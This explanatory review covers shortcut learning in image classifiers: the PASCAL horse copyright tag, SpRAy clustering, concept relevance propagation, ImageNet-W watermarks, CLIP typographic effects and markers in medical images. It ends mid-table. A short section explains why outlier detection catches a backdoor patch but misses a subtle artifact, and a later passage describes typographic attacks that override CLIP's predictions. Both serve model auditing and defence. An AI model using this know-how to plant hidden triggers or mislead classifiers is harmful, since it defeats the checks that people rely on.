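These explanations leave out a difference in the training data. The network was fine-tuned on pictures from the 2012 edition, but the figure of one fifth is for the 2007 edition. If the tag was rarer among the 2012 horses, it would have been less useful for recognizing horses during training. Half the training squares were also mirror images, in which a tag from the bottom left would appear back to front at the bottom right. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the network's design from that of its training.

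### Deep networks that did use the tag

Later work suggests that deep networks can rely on the tag too. In *How Much Can I Trust You?*, Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020) trained VGG16, a 16-layer network, on the 2007 edition. They adapted it from 1,000 outputs to 20, which suggests that it too was pretrained on ImageNet. In their LRP maps for two horse pictures, the tag in the bottom-left corner had high relevance.

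Their method, Bayesian LRP, also tests whether a map depends on the details of one particular network. They switched off some of the network's units at random, computed an LRP map, and repeated this with different units; about 100 repetitions were enough in their experiments. They then made a map from the 5th percentile of each pixel's relevance values. Pixels that are positive in this map, including the tag's, are positive in 95 per cent of the sampled maps. This is a percentage of network versions, not of horse pictures, so it doesn't show how often the network used the tag.

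Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021) repeated the analysis with a broader version of the method in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*. The cautious maps of both example pictures again showed the tag as relevant, and one also showed the rider as relevant.

VGG16 is a deep network, and its input was not much sharper than the Caffe network's. Bykov and colleagues shrank each photograph to 224 pixels on the shorter side, which makes an ordinary landscape picture about 300 pixels wide. They then cropped a square at a random position, which must sometimes have removed the corner with the tag. The network apparently learned to use the tag anyway. Neither depth nor low resolution therefore reliably prevents a network from using the tag, which makes the difference between the 2007 and 2012 pictures a more plausible explanation for the Caffe network's behaviour. Fine-tuning that network on the 2007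 pictures would test this directly.

In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues found the tag with a different kind of network. A one-class network learns what normal pictures look like and gives a high score to anything else. Theirs scores each region of the picture on a coarse grid, then adds up those scores to get the picture's overall score. The grid serves as a relevance map, so they didn't need a separate method such as LRP to work backwards from the overall score.

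The researchers used ImageNet pictures as the normal examples and PASCAL horse pictures as the abnormal ones. They expected the horses to have the highest scores, but in several pictures the copyright tag scored highest, and in others bars, grids and fences did. This task differs from telling PASCAL horses apart from other PASCAL pictures. ImageNet also contains horses, and if some were among the normal examples, the animal was a poor clue, which made the network more likely to rely on tags and fences.

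Neither group reports removing the tag from a picture or adding it to one. Their evidence is the relevance of the tag, which makes it likely that the networks used it but doesn't show that it ever changed an answer. Experiments with added marks fill part of this gap. *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024) describes one modelled on the PASCAL horses. The researchers added watermarks to 10 per cent of the horse pictures in a training set of horses and zebras, then searched for the parts of a picture that changed the classifier's answer when altered. The watermark was often one of these parts, although only 5 per cent of all the training pictures had one. The watermarks that changed the answer were spread fairly evenly over the four corners, so a mark doesn't need a fixed position to become a shortcut.

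More recent encoders are also vulnerable. *SwordBench* (2026) deliberately trained classifiers on pictures overlaid with words, and for some combinations of word and class, the wrong word then greatly reduced accuracy.

### What a few edited pictures can prove

If a picture is edited so that only the copyright tag differs, and the classifier's answer changes, the tag (or the editing) caused the change. One such picture is enough to refute the claim that the classifier recognises horses only by the horse. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) similarly argues that, in an extreme case, the relevance map for a single test picture can reveal such a fault.

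A few pictures provide much less evidence of how often the tag decides the classifier's answer. Suppose researchers remove the tag from five randomly chosen tagged horse pictures, and the classifier then misses the horse in all five. With 95 per cent confidence, they can conclude only that this would happen in at least 55 per cent of tagged pictures. With 50 out of 50, the figure rises to 94 per cent. Both figures assume a random choice, and pictures chosen because their maps were bright over the tag are likely to exaggerate the effect. PASCAL has only about 110 tagged horse pictures, so researchers could feasibly edit all of them.

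Further edits are also needed to find out whether the classifier responds to this particular tag, to any lettering in that corner, or to any small pattern with sharp edges. Researchers could paste in different text of the same size, or move the tag to another corner. If the division into areas is as important as Lapuschkin and colleagues think, a tag at the top right should have much less effect on the Fisher vector model.

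An insertion test on a whole test set measures the effect more directly. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) describes such a test for a deep network and a different watermark. The researchers compared the network's predictions, class by class, on a test set without watermarks and on a copy with the watermark added to every picture. The watermark consistently pushed the network towards predicting "rook", whatever the picture showed. The equivalent test for the PASCAL horses would be to paste the tag onto every test picture without a horse and count the false positives.

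## Finding artifacts across a whole dataset

An insertion test can only check an artifact that someone already suspects. Researchers found the horse tag because one relevance map happened to be bright over it. ImageNet has more than a million training pictures, so at ten seconds per map, one person would need over a year of full-time work to look at them all, and would probably stop noticing small marks long before the end.

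Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar relevance maps so that a person only has to look at a few pictures from each group.

### From relevance maps to clusters

The analysis usually covers one class at a time. The researchers compute an LRP map for every picture in the class, then shrink each map to a grid of 20 × 20 cells by adding up the relevance in each cell. This turns every picture into a list of 400 numbers. Grids with 5, 10 or 50 cells per side gave much the same results.

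Next, they link each map to its k nearest neighbours, the maps whose numbers differ least from its own. k is the logarithm of the number of maps, or about 6 for 300 maps. Links go both ways, even if only one map has the other among its nearest neighbours. Maps that are bright over the same corner will mostly link to one another, so a shared strategy should appear as a group with many links inside it and few to other maps.

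The graph Laplacian is a matrix that makes such groups easy to find. Let W be a table with a 1 for every linked pair of maps and a 0 for every other pair, and let D be a table with each map's number of links on the diagonal. The Laplacian is L = D − W. If each map i gets a number fᵢ, then

fᵀLf = sum of (fᵢ − fⱼ)² over all linked pairs

This sum is zero only if every two linked maps have the same number. If the maps form several groups with no links between them, each group can have its own number and the sum is still zero.

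An eigenvector of L is a set of such numbers that L only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If the squares of the numbers add up to 1, the eigenvalue equals the sum above. L therefore has one eigenvalue of zero for each completely separate group and one close to zero for each almost separate group.

In a set of six maps, for example, three might be bright over the horse and three over the tag, with each map linked to the other two in its group. The eigenvalues are then 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Adding one link between the two groups changes them to 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. The jump after the second value, called an eigengap, still indicates two groups. The eigenvector for 0.44 is proportional to (1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1, −1), and the signs show which group each map belongs to.

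With real data, the researchers use several eigenvectors and a standard clustering algorithm to group the maps. They also normalise L so that the eigenvalues are comparable between classes of different sizes. Finally, they look at the pictures in each cluster, often using t-SNE, which plots similar items close together in two dimensions.

### Four ways to recognise a horse

For the Fisher vector model's horse maps, Lapuschkin and colleagues found clear gaps after the third and fourth eigenvalues. The four clusters corresponded to four strategies:

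- a horse and rider
- a copyright tag in a portrait-format picture
- hurdles and other surroundings of competitive riding
- a copyright tag in a landscape-format picture

The tag probably produced two clusters because resizing pictures of different shapes to the same square grid moves and distorts the tag. All the tagged pictures came from one horse-themed online collection, so comparing image sources across classes could have found them.

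Clustering the photographs themselves grouped them by colour and composition. The tag covers too few pixels to affect either much, so this did not reveal it. The neural network's horse maps formed a single cluster, as expected of a classifier that did not use the tag.

The researchers then ranked all 20 classes by their second eigenvalue, which is low when a class nearly splits into two groups. For the Fisher vector model, horses ranked first and boats second. This ranking was a much better warning than the outside-inside relevance ratio, which had not singled out horses.

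The researchers found the neural network's padding shortcut using the same ranking. The aeroplane class ranked third for that network, and one small cluster contained pictures with high relevance along the top and bottom edges. They had missed this when they looked through maps from all 20 classes. The outside-inside ratio had not revealed it either, because the network mostly used the aeroplane itself.

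To test the shortcut, they compared the original padding, which repeated the edge pixels, with five other ways of making a picture square. On average, all five lowered the "aeroplane" score of pictures that contained an aeroplane. Random noise lowered it most, and plain sky blue lowered it less than a random colour or cropping did. On pictures without an aeroplane, sky-blue padding raised the score. The effect was stronger on about 3,800 landscape-format pictures, which need padding at the top and bottom, than on about 900 portrait-format ones, which need it at the sides. This fits the training pictures, since photos taken with the camera pointed at the sky often show only sky at the top and bottom.

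### Ranking a thousand classes

Comparing eigenvalues by eye is practical for 20 classes but not for ImageNet's 1,000. Anders and colleagues replaced this step with a separability score based on Fisher discriminant analysis, a method for finding the directions in which groups differ most. The score is high when clusters are far apart and each cluster is compact. In one dimension, and before normalisation, it is the ratio

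Σₖ (μₖ − μ)² / Σₖ Σₓ (x − μₖ)²

where μₖ is the mean of cluster k, μ is the overall mean, and the inner sum covers every point x in the cluster. For the clusters {0, 1, 2} and {10, 11, 12}, the ratio is 50/4, or 12.5. If the second cluster is {3, 4, 5}, the ratio falls to 4.5/4, or about 1.1. The researchers apply the score to the numbers that the eigenvectors assign to each map, then average it over several ways of dividing the maps into clusters.

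They tested the method on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten white digits. They made ten versions of the dataset, colouring a fifth of the images of one digit in each, and trained a small network on each version. To see which networks had learned the colour, they coloured every image in the validation set. The networks classified 98 to 99 per cent of white digits correctly, and all did worse on coloured ones.

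The maps split clearly into coloured and white digits for 0, 1, 3, 6, 7 and 9. For all of these except 1, the network's accuracy on coloured digits was below 30 per cent, so it had evidently learned the colour. The digit 1 had a high separability score although the colour caused comparatively little confusion. The networks for 2 and 4 had barely learned the colour, so their low scores were correct. The clearest miss was 8, where the score was close to zero although the network often mistook other coloured digits for eights.

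These results also depended on the researchers keeping the maps' red, green and blue channels separate. Adding the channels together, as people often do to display a map, could have hidden an artifact that consists only of colour.

Anders and colleagues scored every ImageNet class using VGG16 maps. They looked for likely artifacts in the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 chosen at random. Within each set they calculated the AUC, which here is the probability that a class with an artifact has a higher score than a class without one. The AUC was high among the top 20 classes and near chance (0.5) in the other two sets. They conclude that a high score is an excellent indicator of an artifact, but a low score does not rule one out.

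The random set is the fairest test of the whole ranking, and its result is weak, so the score seems useful mainly for deciding which classes to inspect first. The check also relied on the researchers' own judgement of whether the pictures contained an artifact, which does not show whether the network used it.

### What the clusters contained

The ImageNet clusters included these:

| Class | What the pictures in a cluster share |
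|---|---|
| Garbage truck | The same watermark at the bottom left |
| Carton | Chinese characters across the middle and a watermark from the shopping site Alibaba at the bottom right |
| Mountain bike | A grey border and a watermark |
| Stole | Rounded corners in one cluster, mannequin heads in another |
| Jigsaw puzzle | The same pattern of puzzle-piece outlines |
| Laptop | The same computer-drawn lid on a white background, with different designs printed on it |
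| Swimming trunks | Bare male torsos |

The Alibaba watermark also appears in many other classes. Mannequin heads and torsos are part of what the pictures depict, so they are possible shortcuts but not artifacts.

A person still has to judge each cluster. Among 32 clusters of swimming-trunks pictures, the two that contributed most to the separability score contained good examples of swimming trunks, and the cluster of torsos ranked third. The stole pictures with rounded corners all show the same person wearing the same blue stole, so the cluster alone isn't enough to tell which of these features the network used. Even an obvious mark may have little effect on accuracy, which fell only slightly when the researchers added the garbage-truck watermark to every validation picture.

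Anders and colleagues clustered relevance inside the network as well as at the pixels. The laptop lid and the grey border, which occupy nearly the same pixels in each image, stood out most at the input. The torsos, which vary in position and pose, stood out most at an intermediate layer. A watermark that moves around the picture might also be easier to find there, since its pixel-level relevance maps would have little in common.

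### Why outlier detection works on backdoors

A simpler way to look for artifacts would be to search each class for unusual pictures, without relevance maps. Anders and colleagues tried this on their two CIFAR-10 datasets with a method called Spectral Signature. For each label, the method finds the direction in which the network's internal representations of the pictures with that label vary most. A picture's outlier score is its squared distance from the class average along that direction.

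The AUC was 1.0 for the backdoor, meaning every picture with the patch had a higher outlier score than every picture without it. It was barely above 0.5 for the artifact. The patch was the same in both datasets, so it can't explain the difference.

The method detects the relabelled ships and frogs whatever mark they carry, because they differ from aeroplanes in many ways besides the patch. Adding the patch to a picture of a real aeroplane changes it only slightly.

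A small addition to the pictures is hard to detect because it contributes little variance. If a share p of a class lies at a distance d from the rest, the gap contributes p(1 − p)d² to the variance in its direction, or about 0.19d² when p is a quarter. Suppose that ordinary background differences, such as sky or runway, produce a variance of 4 in another direction. A patch that shifts the representation of a quarter of the pictures by 1 adds only about 0.19, so the method will pick out the background differences instead. The shift would have to exceed about 4.6 for the gap alone to contribute more variance than the background.

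Relevance maps can help because they leave out much of the variation that the network doesn't use. But the researchers tested SpRAy on coloured digits, not on these patches, so the experiment doesn't show that SpRAy would have found the artifact. Both networks were also poor classifiers, with accuracy below 50 per cent on unmarked pictures.

### Following a watermark into other classes

SpRAy compares pictures within a class, but one website's watermark can appear in many classes. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to trace such a watermark through the network's filters, which each respond to one type of pattern wherever it occurs in the picture.

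Concept relevance propagation (CRP) starts like LRP, by passing the score backwards from the output. At a chosen layer, it sets the relevance of every filter except the one under study to zero, then passes the remaining relevance down to the pixels. Suppose a class has a score of 10 and three filters have relevance of 5, 3 and 2. An ordinary map combines all three, while a map for the second filter alone adds up to about 3 and shows which parts of the image that contribution came from.

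To learn what pattern the filter responds to, the researchers collect the pictures in which the filter was most relevant to the network's answer. An older method collects the pictures that activate the filter most strongly, whether or not this affects the answer. For several filters in a VGG16 network, the older method suggested that they responded to white strokes in general, while the relevance-based examples showed that the network used them for written characters.

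They had picked out these filters while studying an ImageNet picture of a safe with a watermark across the middle. They ranked the filters by relevance in the watermarked area and switched off the top 20 one after another. The filters had contributed to the prediction "safe" but were not decisive, so the network evidently used other features of the picture too.

Achtibat and colleagues then searched in the other direction, starting with one of the filters, number 361, and finding the classes in which it was most relevant. These included whistle, mop, screw, mosquito net and can opener, and pictures in all five classes had similar thin white lettering. Some of the lettering was hard to see, but the maps for filter 361 confirmed that the relevance came from it.

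The search also found that the network used the same filter for pumas' whiskers and the threads of spider's webs. Deleting the filter to remove the watermark shortcut could therefore make the network worse at recognising pumas and webs.

This search has to start from a known mark, but it can then find classes in which that mark is too rare or too faint to form a noticeable cluster of its own.

The researchers also tested whether CRP helps people judge a possible shortcut. They trained two classifiers, only one of which had learned to use a thick black border, and asked people whether the border had affected particular predictions. With CRP maps and example pictures, participants were right in 89 per cent of the cases where the border had affected the prediction and 73 per cent of those where it hadn't. With Grad-CAM, a widely used heatmap method, the figures were 75 and 53 per cent. With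 Integrated Gradients, another common method, they were 54 and 50 per cent, which is close to guessing, although these participants were the most confident. Participants knew which artifact to look for, so the study doesn't show how well they would have discovered it themselves.

### Clusters as group labels

Many methods for correcting a shortcut need group labels, which record each picture's class and whether the artifact is present. Adding these labels to a large dataset by hand takes a lot of work. If one SpRAy cluster contains the pictures with a watermark and another contains those without, a developer could label each cluster as a whole.

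Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested how accurate such labels are when exceptions to the shortcut are rare. In one version of each of four datasets, 490 of the 500 pictures in a class had the feature the classifier could use as a shortcut for that class, and the other ten had the opposite feature. These ten are especially useful for correcting a classifier because the shortcut gives the wrong answer on them. The table shows how many pictures SpRAy placed in each class's group of exceptions, and how many of these belonged there.

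| Task | Misleading feature | Labelled as exceptions in each class | Correctly labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | Brightness of the background | 10 and 11 | 10 and 9 |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 30 and 12 | 6 and 7 |
| Healthy tissue or cancer | Colour cast from the hospital | No usable labels, and 11 | 8 in the second class |
| Blond or not | Sex of the person | No usable labels | – |

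The labels were nearly perfect for the squares, an artificial dataset with a simple cue. Among pictures of people who were not smiling, SpRAy found six of the ten real exceptions but also labelled 24 ordinary pictures as exceptions, so only 20 per cent of those labels were correct. On a fifth dataset, of ovarian follicles, the researchers kept the natural imbalance, and between 63 and 97 per cent of the labels in each group were correct.

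The result was poorer for the watermark than for the horse tag, partly because the watermark did not divide the images into clear groups. Delzer and Bender put a watermark on every face and varied its opacity continuously, whereas the horse tag was either present or absent and appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. They also suggest that the exceptions were too few and too varied to have a consistent pattern of relevance.

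In some cases the clusters reflected a different feature. One group of tissue pictures had a black bar across part of the image, and all of these pictures in the researchers' sample were in the healthy class. A developer would want to know about this artifact, but a cluster based on it doesn't label images by the hospital's colour cast. For hair colour, the clusters often followed the background colour instead of the person's sex.

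The labels also took more manual work than the method's description suggests. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable results, possibly because the groups differed so much in size. The researchers therefore plotted the maps and drew the cluster boundaries by hand, after trying many settings and network layers. They knew which feature they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have obtained the same labels. Correcting the classifiers with the SpRAy labels generally gave worse results than using the true labels.

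## Watermarks in ImageNet classifiers and web-trained encoders

The half-transparent Chinese characters on ImageNet's carton pictures are the best measured of the marks that Anders and colleagues found by clustering relevance maps. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) reports that the characters are the names of carton factories or of people to contact there.

In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) found the watermark in 42 of 100 randomly chosen carton images from the training set. Allowing for sampling error, the share in the whole class is probably between 32 and 52 per cent. The watermark is about twice as common in ImageNet's carton images as the copyright tag was in PASCAL's horse images.

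None of the 50 carton pictures in ImageNet's validation set has the watermark. This is odd, because ImageNet's developers gathered the training and validation sets in the same way. If 42 per cent of the available pictures had the watermark, the chance of drawing 50 without it would be less than one in 100 billion, so the two sets must differ in some way that the published description leaves out.

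The validation cartons lack the watermark, so they can be used to test whether a classifier relies on this particular mark. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network often used as a baseline, recognised 48 per cent of them, compared with 76 per cent of pictures overall. Li and colleagues attribute the low carton score to the missing watermark. But cartons are also easy to confuse with crates and packets, so the score alone doesn't show that the watermark is the cause.

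### Why the middle of the picture matters

The second mark on the carton pictures, in the bottom-right corner, is often a web address or a timestamp. Chormai and colleagues think networks are unlikely to have learned it, because developers usually crop it out.

A common preprocessing method shrinks an image until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then keeps the central 224 by 224 square. A landscape photograph with a 4:3 aspect ratio shrinks to about 341 by 256 pixels, so the crop removes about 58 pixels from each side and 16 each from the top and bottom. This cuts off most small text in a corner, but a line of text across the middle loses at most its ends.

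Cropping only partly protects against corner marks, because many developers crop at random positions during training and some of those crops include the mark. The PASCAL horse tag was also in a corner, and it still had high relevance for VGG16.

Chormai and colleagues tested whether the central watermark changes VGG16's answers, using pictures of cartons and the four classes the model most often confused with them: crate, envelope, packet and safe. They extracted three watermarks from training pictures and pasted one of them, at half opacity, onto a quarter of the pictures in the other four classes. Accuracy fell from about 82 per cent to 76. Across the five classes, one picture in five had a pasted watermark, so a fall of 6 points means that about 30 per cent of the marked pictures went from right to wrong. These four classes are the easiest to push towards "carton", since most of them already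 look like boxes.

### ImageNet-W

Li and colleagues extended the test to all 1,000 classes. Their benchmark, ImageNet-W, is a copy of the validation set with the Chinese word for "shortcut" written three times across the middle of every picture in half-transparent white. The font size is 36 pixels on a picture 224 pixels wide, so the six characters span nearly the full width. The researchers enlarged the text in proportion for networks that take larger pictures.

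They compared each network's accuracy with and without the watermark, both over all classes and on cartons alone. The table gives some of their results, in per cent and percentage points. Networks whose names begin with ViT are vision transformers, a newer type that divides a picture into square patches.

| Network | Training data | Accuracy without watermark | Change, all classes | Change, cartons |
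|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1 | −26.7 | +40 |
| ResNet-50 (MoCo v3) | ImageNet, with labels for the last layer only | 74.6 | −20.7 | +44 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 79.6 | −6.2 | +34 |
| ViT-H/14 (MAE) | ImageNet | 86.9 | −3.5 | +30 |
| ViT-H/14 (SWAG) | 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, then ImageNet | 88.5 | −3.1 | +18 |
| ViT-L/14 (CLIP) | OpenAI's captioned web pictures | 76.5 | −4.4 | +12 |
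| ViT-H/14 (CLIP) | LAION-2B | 77.9 | −3.6 | +16 |

In all 32 networks on their longest list, overall accuracy fell and carton accuracy rose. In their main comparison, overall accuracy fell by about 11 points on average and carton accuracy rose by about 27. ResNet-50 recognised 88 per cent of the cartons once they had a watermark, which supports the explanation for its low score without one. There are only 50 carton pictures, so each one changes carton accuracy by 2 points, and small differences between networks in the last column mean little.

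The overall fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, because large letters across a picture also hide part of the object. Li and colleagues therefore measured the probability that each network assigned to "carton", averaged over all 50,000 pictures. For ResNet-50 it was 0.07 per cent without the watermark, close to the 0.1 per cent expected for one of a thousand classes. The watermark raised it to about 7.6 per cent, and the network classified pictures of goldfish, hens and ostriches as cartons. But this rise is much smaller than the 26.7-point fall in accuracy, so many of the wrong answers were probably other classes.

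### Other texts

The researchers also replaced the text and tested ResNet-50 again:

| Text | Change, all classes | Change, cartons |
|---|---|---|
| "Shortcut" three times, Chinese | −26.6 | +40 |
| "Shortcut" twice, Korean | −12.3 | +34 |
| "One two three four five six", Chinese | −6.1 | +22 |
| "Shortcut", Japanese | −2.7 | +18 |
| "Shortcut", English | −6.4 | +8 |
| "abcdefghijkl" | −5.5 | +4 |
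| "Shortcut", Arabic | −7.8 | +4 |

The Japanese word lowered overall accuracy the least but raised carton accuracy by 18 points, while the Arabic word lowered overall accuracy almost three times as much and raised carton accuracy by only 4 points. Covering part of the picture therefore can't explain the rise in "carton" answers.

Li and colleagues conclude that the network responds to the presence of a watermark, not its content. But the watermark's appearance matters a good deal. Chinese numerals, which have few strokes, had a smaller effect than Korean, so the cue seems to be a row of dense, square characters rather than Chinese specifically. The researchers chose the first text for ImageNet-W partly because it had the largest effect, so the 26.7-point drop is closer to a worst case for ResNet-50 than to the effect of a typical watermark.

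### Beyond cartons

ImageNet-W measures the effect on one suspected class. *Mark My Words* (Bykov, Müller and Höhne, 2023) checked every class output of 20 networks pretrained on ImageNet, from the early AlexNet to recent vision transformers.

The experiment used 998 ImageNet pictures and four marked copies of each, one with Chinese characters, one with Latin, one with Hindi and one with digits. Each mark was a string of seven random characters at a random position. The Chinese, Latin and Hindi characters came from the 20 most common in each script. Random strings have no consistent meaning, and random positions keep the result from depending on the middle of the picture.

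For each output, they then calculated the AUC, here the probability that the output is higher for a randomly chosen marked picture than for a randomly chosen unmarked one. An output that ignores the mark has an AUC of about 0.5. A high AUC requires a large effect, because the two pictures usually show different things, which also makes their scores differ. If the scores follow a normal distribution, an AUC of 0.95 means the mark shifts the output by about 2.3 standard deviations.

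Chinese characters produced much higher AUCs than the other three kinds of text. The outputs that responded to them included "carton", "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", which have little to do with writing but are all things an online shop might sell. For the other kinds of text, the highest AUCs belonged to classes such as "web site" and "book jacket", where lettering is part of what the picture shows, so a network that responds to Latin letters there isn't necessarily making a mistake.

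The number of affected outputs varied between networks. In GoogLeNet, up to 285 of the 1,000 outputs were highly sensitive to Chinese characters. This helps explain why the "carton" class alone didn't seem to account for the accuracy lost on ImageNet-W.

Some outputs had an AUC well below 0.5 for Chinese characters, meaning that they were usually lower when the characters were present. A network can learn this even if none of the training pictures for that class have watermarks. If watermarks are common on pictures of brooms and cartons but never appear on pictures of some bird, then a watermark is evidence against that bird, and the network can improve its training score by lowering the bird's output whenever it detects one. This dependence is easy to miss because a relevance map for an unmarked bird picture has no watermark to highlight.

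### What a new classifier inherits

Developers often make an encoder by removing the last layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet or a larger collection. They then train a new last layer for their own classes, which is called transfer learning, and often leave the rest of the network unchanged.

The new classifier can then respond to watermarks even if its training pictures have none. Achtibat and colleagues found a filter in VGG16 that responded to thin white lettering, whiskers and spider's webs. Suppose a developer trains a new last layer to recognise cats, using pictures without watermarks, and the layer gives a filter like this a weight of 2 because it responds to whiskers. A watermark that raises the filter's output by 3 would then raise the "cat" score by 6.

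Bykov and colleagues tested this on Caltech-256, a benchmark with 256 object classes. They kept a pretrained DenseNet-161 encoder fixed and trained only a new last layer. Some of the new outputs were highly sensitive to Chinese characters. This sensitivity fell considerably when they removed the most sensitive 0.5 per cent of the encoder's output features, about 11 of some 2,200. Much of the sensitivity therefore came through the encoder, even if Caltech-256 itself contains such marks.

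Training the whole network on new data can also add a dependence on watermarks. Li and colleagues' longer list includes four networks trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures before ImageNet. When the researchers adapted only the last layer to ImageNet, the watermark raised carton accuracy by 6 to 22 points. In the versions with every layer retrained on ImageNet, the increase was larger for all four networks, at 18 to 30 points. This suggests that much of the carton shortcut came from ImageNet's carton pictures, and that the earlier training on far more pictures did not prevent it.

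In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), researchers fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 to tell landbirds from waterbirds. A half-transparent "© PHOTOSTOCK" watermark matched the type of bird in 90 per cent of the fine-tuning pictures, and the background matched it in 95 per cent. On new pictures with the same correlations, the network was right 98.9 per cent of the time. When the researchers grouped pictures by bird, background and watermark, its accuracy in the worst group was 66.5 per cent. The watermark caused only part of this gap, since by the researchers' measure the network relied more on the background.

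### Encoders trained on captions

CLIP learns without class labels. Its developers trained two encoders, one for images and one for text, on 400 million captioned pictures from the web so that a picture and its caption get similar lists of numbers. As *Not What You Asked For* (2026) explains, CLIP can then classify pictures without further training. A user writes a phrase such as "a photo of a carton" for each class, and CLIP assigns the picture to the class whose phrase is most similar to it. Researchers call this zero-shot classification.

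The ImageNet-W watermark raised a zero-shot CLIP classifier's accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 points, even though the classifier was never trained on ImageNet's carton labels. Li and colleagues found similar watermarks in carton pictures from LAION, which supplied the training data for several versions of CLIP. They describe this as the first known real-world shortcut in a dataset of that size.

The effect is much weaker in CLIP than in ResNet-50. A rise of 12 to 16 points is only six to eight pictures. On a second test set, which has just ten cartons, two of the four CLIP models tested recognised no more cartons with the watermark than without it. Averaged over all classes, the probability of "carton" rose by no more than 0.03 points, compared with 7.56 for ResNet-50. The watermark apparently makes CLIP more likely to choose "carton" only when the picture already shows something like a box.

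Two of the CLIP models have the same design but different training data. On carton pictures, the watermark raised the average probability of "carton" by 13.8 points in the model trained on LAION and by 1.8 points in the one trained on OpenAI's own collection. Watermarked cartons in LAION could explain the difference, but OpenAI has not published its collection, so outsiders can't count the watermarks in it.

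*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* describes a similar test with garbage trucks, another ImageNet class with a recurring logo. To find out why an encoder gives two pictures similar lists of numbers, the researchers used BiLRP, an extension of LRP that divides the similarity among pairs of places, one in each picture. For two garbage trucks, much of CLIP's similarity came from the lettering in the lower-left corner of both pictures. In SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two encoders trained on altered copies of pictures without captions, the similarity came from the trucks.

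The researchers then trained a simple classifier on CLIP's output to distinguish eight kinds of truck. It classified 85.0 per cent of the original pictures correctly, and 80.5 per cent when every picture had the logo. The researchers attribute CLIP's use of text to its training task, since words in a picture often help to match it to a caption. This task therefore favours preserving information about lettering of any kind, and a classifier trained on CLIP's output can connect a particular logo with a particular class.

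### Words that work through their meaning

CLIP can also respond to what a word means. If someone writes "church" across a picture of a goldfish, the image encoder's output moves towards the embedding of the phrase "a photo of a church". Researchers call the deliberate use of this effect a typographic attack. The watermark on a photo of a carton works differently, because it is a clue to where the photo came from.

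*SwordBench* recently compared three encoders. The researchers chose ten ImageNet classes and trained a small classifier on each encoder's output, using pictures overlaid with the name of their own class in transparent letters. They then put the wrong class name on test pictures. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell as a result.

| Picture | Word on it | CLIP | SigLIP | DINOv2 |
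|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | "husky" | 42 | 16 | 0 |
| Goldfish | "church" | 24 | 12 | 0 |

SigLIP, like CLIP, learns from captioned pictures, while DINOv2 learns from pictures alone. The figures exaggerate what a stray word would do in ordinary use, because the researchers selected these two pairs for the large damage and had deliberately taught the classifiers that the word matches the picture. Each class also has only 50 test pictures, so the largest loss is 21 cat pictures.

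This training also makes it harder to tell how much of the loss comes from meaning, since a classifier could learn to connect the shape of the word "husky" with huskies without using the word's meaning. Zero-shot tests avoid this problem because they don't train a classifier on marked pictures. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) reports that overlaid words can override a picture's content, and its experiments cover five versions of CLIP. *Dyslexify* (2025) traces the effect to certain attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between patches, in the second half of CLIP's layers. These heads carry information about written text to the encoder's final output. Switching them off made CLIP much less vulnerable to overlaid words and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than 1 per cent, so CLIP seems to process text and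 objects partly separately.

Changing a watermark's words while keeping its style shows whether a classifier responds to the text's meaning or uses the mark as a clue to the image's source. The prediction should follow the new word in the first case and still be pushed towards the original class in the second. ImageNet-W fits the second case, because its text means "shortcut" and the prediction is still "carton". The original watermarks are more ambiguous. They name carton factories, so an encoder that had learned some Chinese from captions could get "carton" from either the meaning or the style. The garbage-truck logo is also ambiguous, and replacing its letters with others of the same size and colour would help to separate the two effects.

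*SwordBench* suggests that DINOv2 was unaffected because it never learned to connect writing with meaning. Lacking that connection would not necessarily protect it from a watermark like the one on the cartons. MoCo v3 also learned from pictures alone, but after its last layer was trained on ImageNet's labels, the watermark raised its carton accuracy by 44 points, more than it raised the ordinary ResNet-50's.

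## Markers, rulers and burned-in text in medical images

Most marks in medical images come from the staff who examine the patient, whereas the watermarks on ImageNet's carton pictures came from the businesses that published the pictures. How staff mark an image depends partly on where they work and what they suspect, so a mark can correlate with the diagnosis without anyone intending it.

| Mark | Why staff add it | Why it can coincide with a label |
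|---|---|---|
| Side marker on an X-ray, often a metal token | To show which side of the patient is which | Hospitals use different markers and have different shares of sick patients |
| Ink around a mole | To guide a surgeon | Doctors mostly remove moles that look suspicious |
| Ruler beside a mole | To record its size | Doctors are more likely to want a size on record if they think the mole is cancer |
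| Coloured patch beside a mole | To calibrate the picture's colours | Some sources use patches and others don't |
| Text and calipers (small crosses at the ends of a measurement) on an ultrasound image | To name and measure a part of the body | Each part has its own label and its own way of being measured |

### Pneumonia and hospital tokens

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a hospital network in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2 per cent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2 per cent from the NIH and 1.0 per cent from Indiana.

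The researchers trained networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai, NIH or both, and tested them on X-rays from other patients. The table gives the AUC, which measures how well the networks ranked X-rays with pneumonia above those without.

| Trained on | Mount Sinai | NIH | Mount Sinai and NIH mixed | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
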